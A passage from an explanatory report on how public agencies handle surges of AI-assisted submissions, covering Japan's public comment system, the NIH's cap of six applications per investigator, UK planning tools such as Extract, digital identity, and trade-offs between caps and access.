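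The steps reported that May were milder. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications decided to replace consecutive receipt numbers with random ones, which ended the contest for round numbers without burdening anyone else. It also told other ministries that they could publish rounded totals. Masaki is less comfortable with rounding, because the number of comments still reflects public opinion, even if it shouldn't decide the policy. Exact totals also help outsiders notice when comments go missing.

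### The limit on US research applications

A cap works better if the agency already knows who is applying. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, accepts at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. The policy, published in NIH (2025), took effect with applications due on 25 September 2025. New proposals, renewals, revisions and resubmissions count toward the limit, but training and conference grants are exempt.

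The agency said AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The cap would remove at least 34 applications from an investigator who submitted 40, but it doesn't prevent many investigators from each applying somewhat more often. If AI leads 1,000 investigators to apply twice a year instead of once, reviewers have 1,000 more applications to read, even though every investigator is well under the limit.

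Researchers can't get around the cap by adding a co-leader to an application. Wake Forest CTSI's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications & FAQ's* (2026) explains that an application with several principal investigators counts towards the limit of each. A large laboratory could still file some of its ideas under junior colleagues' names.

The cap can also hurt careful applicants. Someone whose three proposals are all rejected uses up the whole allowance by resubmitting them.

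Under the same notice, NIH will not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's original ideas, and it can suspend or end a grant if it detects AI use later. This rule is much harder to enforce than the cap, which only requires staff to count the applications under each name. NIH plans to rely on detection technology, which risks false accusations.

The limit was still in place in 2026, according to WashU's *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations*. The agency expected it to affect relatively few investigators, so the limit's main benefit may be to stop rare behaviour from becoming common.

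### Shorter forms and digital identity

An agency can use its form to limit the length of submissions. If 500 residents each send 2,000 words about a new road, an officer who reads 200 words a minute would need about 83 hours to read them all. A 500-word limit would reduce that to about 21 hours.

A form can also leave no room for the most useful comment. If the road form has boxes only for traffic, noise and trees, a resident who knows about an unmapped drain under the route has nowhere to mention it. An open box would solve that, and people with evidence could attach it to the form with a one-sentence summary.

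Strict length limits can lead people to send more submissions. Japan's comment site limits comments to 6,000 characters. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, points out in *Government’s alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025) that official documents can run to hundreds of pages, so someone may need several comments to respond properly. Blocking repeat comments would then keep the most careful readers from responding in full. If they could label a comment "part 2 of 3", the site could keep its limit and still accept their whole response.

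To cap submissions from the general public, an agency needs a reliable way to tell people apart. Schmitz and colleagues recommend connecting the most exposed services to digital identity systems, which more than 100 jurisdictions already have in some form. Software could then enforce a limit per person. It could also save applicants time by filling in details the government already holds.

Requiring digital identity makes most sense for taxes and benefits, where the office has to know who is claiming anyway, and less sense for public comments. Masaki warns that requiring Japan's national identity number would undermine the aim of hearing from the general public, and that foreigners and organisations would be hard to verify. Digital identity also does not reduce how much people write. South Korea has a mandatory system, yet its civil courts are among the 84 cases because filings there have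 become more complex.

Tests that try to tell people from bots are a weaker option, because software can now pass many of them.

### AI tools in English planning

AI tools can help agencies handle more submissions without turning anyone away. In the UK, Schmitz and colleagues found that AI was being used to analyse sentiment in large numbers of comments on councils' local plans. Like the sentiment tools at US agencies, these tools can describe public opinion but may miss the one comment with photographs of a proposed housing site under water.

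Extract, the best-known national tool, uses Google's Gemini model to turn old planning maps and documents into digital data. The government announced it in June 2025 as part of an effort to speed up planning decisions, and planned to offer it to every English council by spring 2026. The government reported that in council trials, Extract converted a record in about three minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand. Extract doesn't assess applications or read objections, so it helps with large volumes of email only by freeing staff from other work.

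Software could also check whether a new application includes all the required documents. Its errors would be easy to overlook because the eight-week limit starts only when the council accepts an application as valid. If a tool wrongly reported a missing drawing in 2% of 1,000 complete applications, 20 applicants would wait longer, but the council would still appear to meet the limit. An officer could prevent most of these delays by checking every application the tool rejected, which would take far less time than checking all 1,000.

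More ambitious systems could decide routine cases alone, but the law restricts this in many places. Schmitz and colleagues also note that AI agents are still difficult to evaluate on government work.

### Access and workload

Many people need help to claim what the law already allows them, for example because they have no lawyer, have a disability that makes writing difficult, or are working in a second language. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that some governments tolerate complicated procedures, or even keep them on purpose, because such procedures limit the number of claims. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, and so assumes that some entitled people will not claim. If a chatbot helps one of them write an appeal, the office gets extra work, but it is work the office already had a duty to do.

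The same reasoning applies to opinions. CNIC argues that an AI-drafted comment represents the view of the person who gave the instructions. This is a fair argument when the person has a view and checks the draft, but less so when 46 people send nearly 4,000 comments.

There is less evidence that AI helps people win than that it helps them file. Claimants in Germany's social courts now challenge refusals more often because doing so is easy, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances have improved. If the success rate held steady, more challenges would still mean more people receiving money they were owed.

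Unlimited filing can also harm people with good claims by making them wait. Suppose an appeals office can decide 1,000 cases a month and starts receiving 1,100. After a year, 1,200 cases are waiting and a new appellant waits about five weeks longer, whether or not they used AI. The Australian government made a similar argument for its fee, since most requests come from people seeking personal information. Even the Australian Conservation Foundation, which wanted any fee to be nominal, accepted that large volumes of automatically generated requests could stop officials from considering genuine ones.

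The eSafety campaign is good evidence that a surge can divert an agency from its work, although the campaign needed only a website. There is weaker evidence that AI alone has caused delays on that scale. An agency therefore has better grounds for addressing a specific problem it has measured than for restricting everyone in case AI is the cause.

| Problem | Measure that fits | What could go wrong |
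|---|---|---|
| A few people send hundreds of submissions | A cap per identified person | They use other people's names, or someone with several real cases gets stuck |
| Thousands of people send similar text | Grouping the copies and answering them once | Staff overlook a new point in one copy |
| Submissions are very long | A word limit, an open box and attachments | People split one text into several |
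| Requests are too vague to process | A form that asks for the subject, dates and type of document | People who don't know what records exist give up |
| References are invented | An automatic look-up at the moment of filing | The software flags real sources that its index lacks |
| More people claim what the law allows | More staff, more money or simpler rules | The government cuts payments to stay within budget |

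A fee doesn't solve any of these problems well. It reduces good submissions along with bad ones, and anyone who pays can still send 200 pages. Many countries also prohibit charging people to apply for welfare. Schmitz and colleagues advise governments to establish which measures are lawful before a surge begins, since a fee or a closed website may otherwise be the only measure they can arrange in time.

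To limit the damage, an agency that has to act at once could cap submissions for three months, announce the end date, exempt first-time filers and take requests by phone from anyone who can't use the form. It should also pick a random sample of the submissions above the cap and decide them anyway. If a third of those were justified, the agency would know that the cap was shutting out people the agency was supposed to serve.
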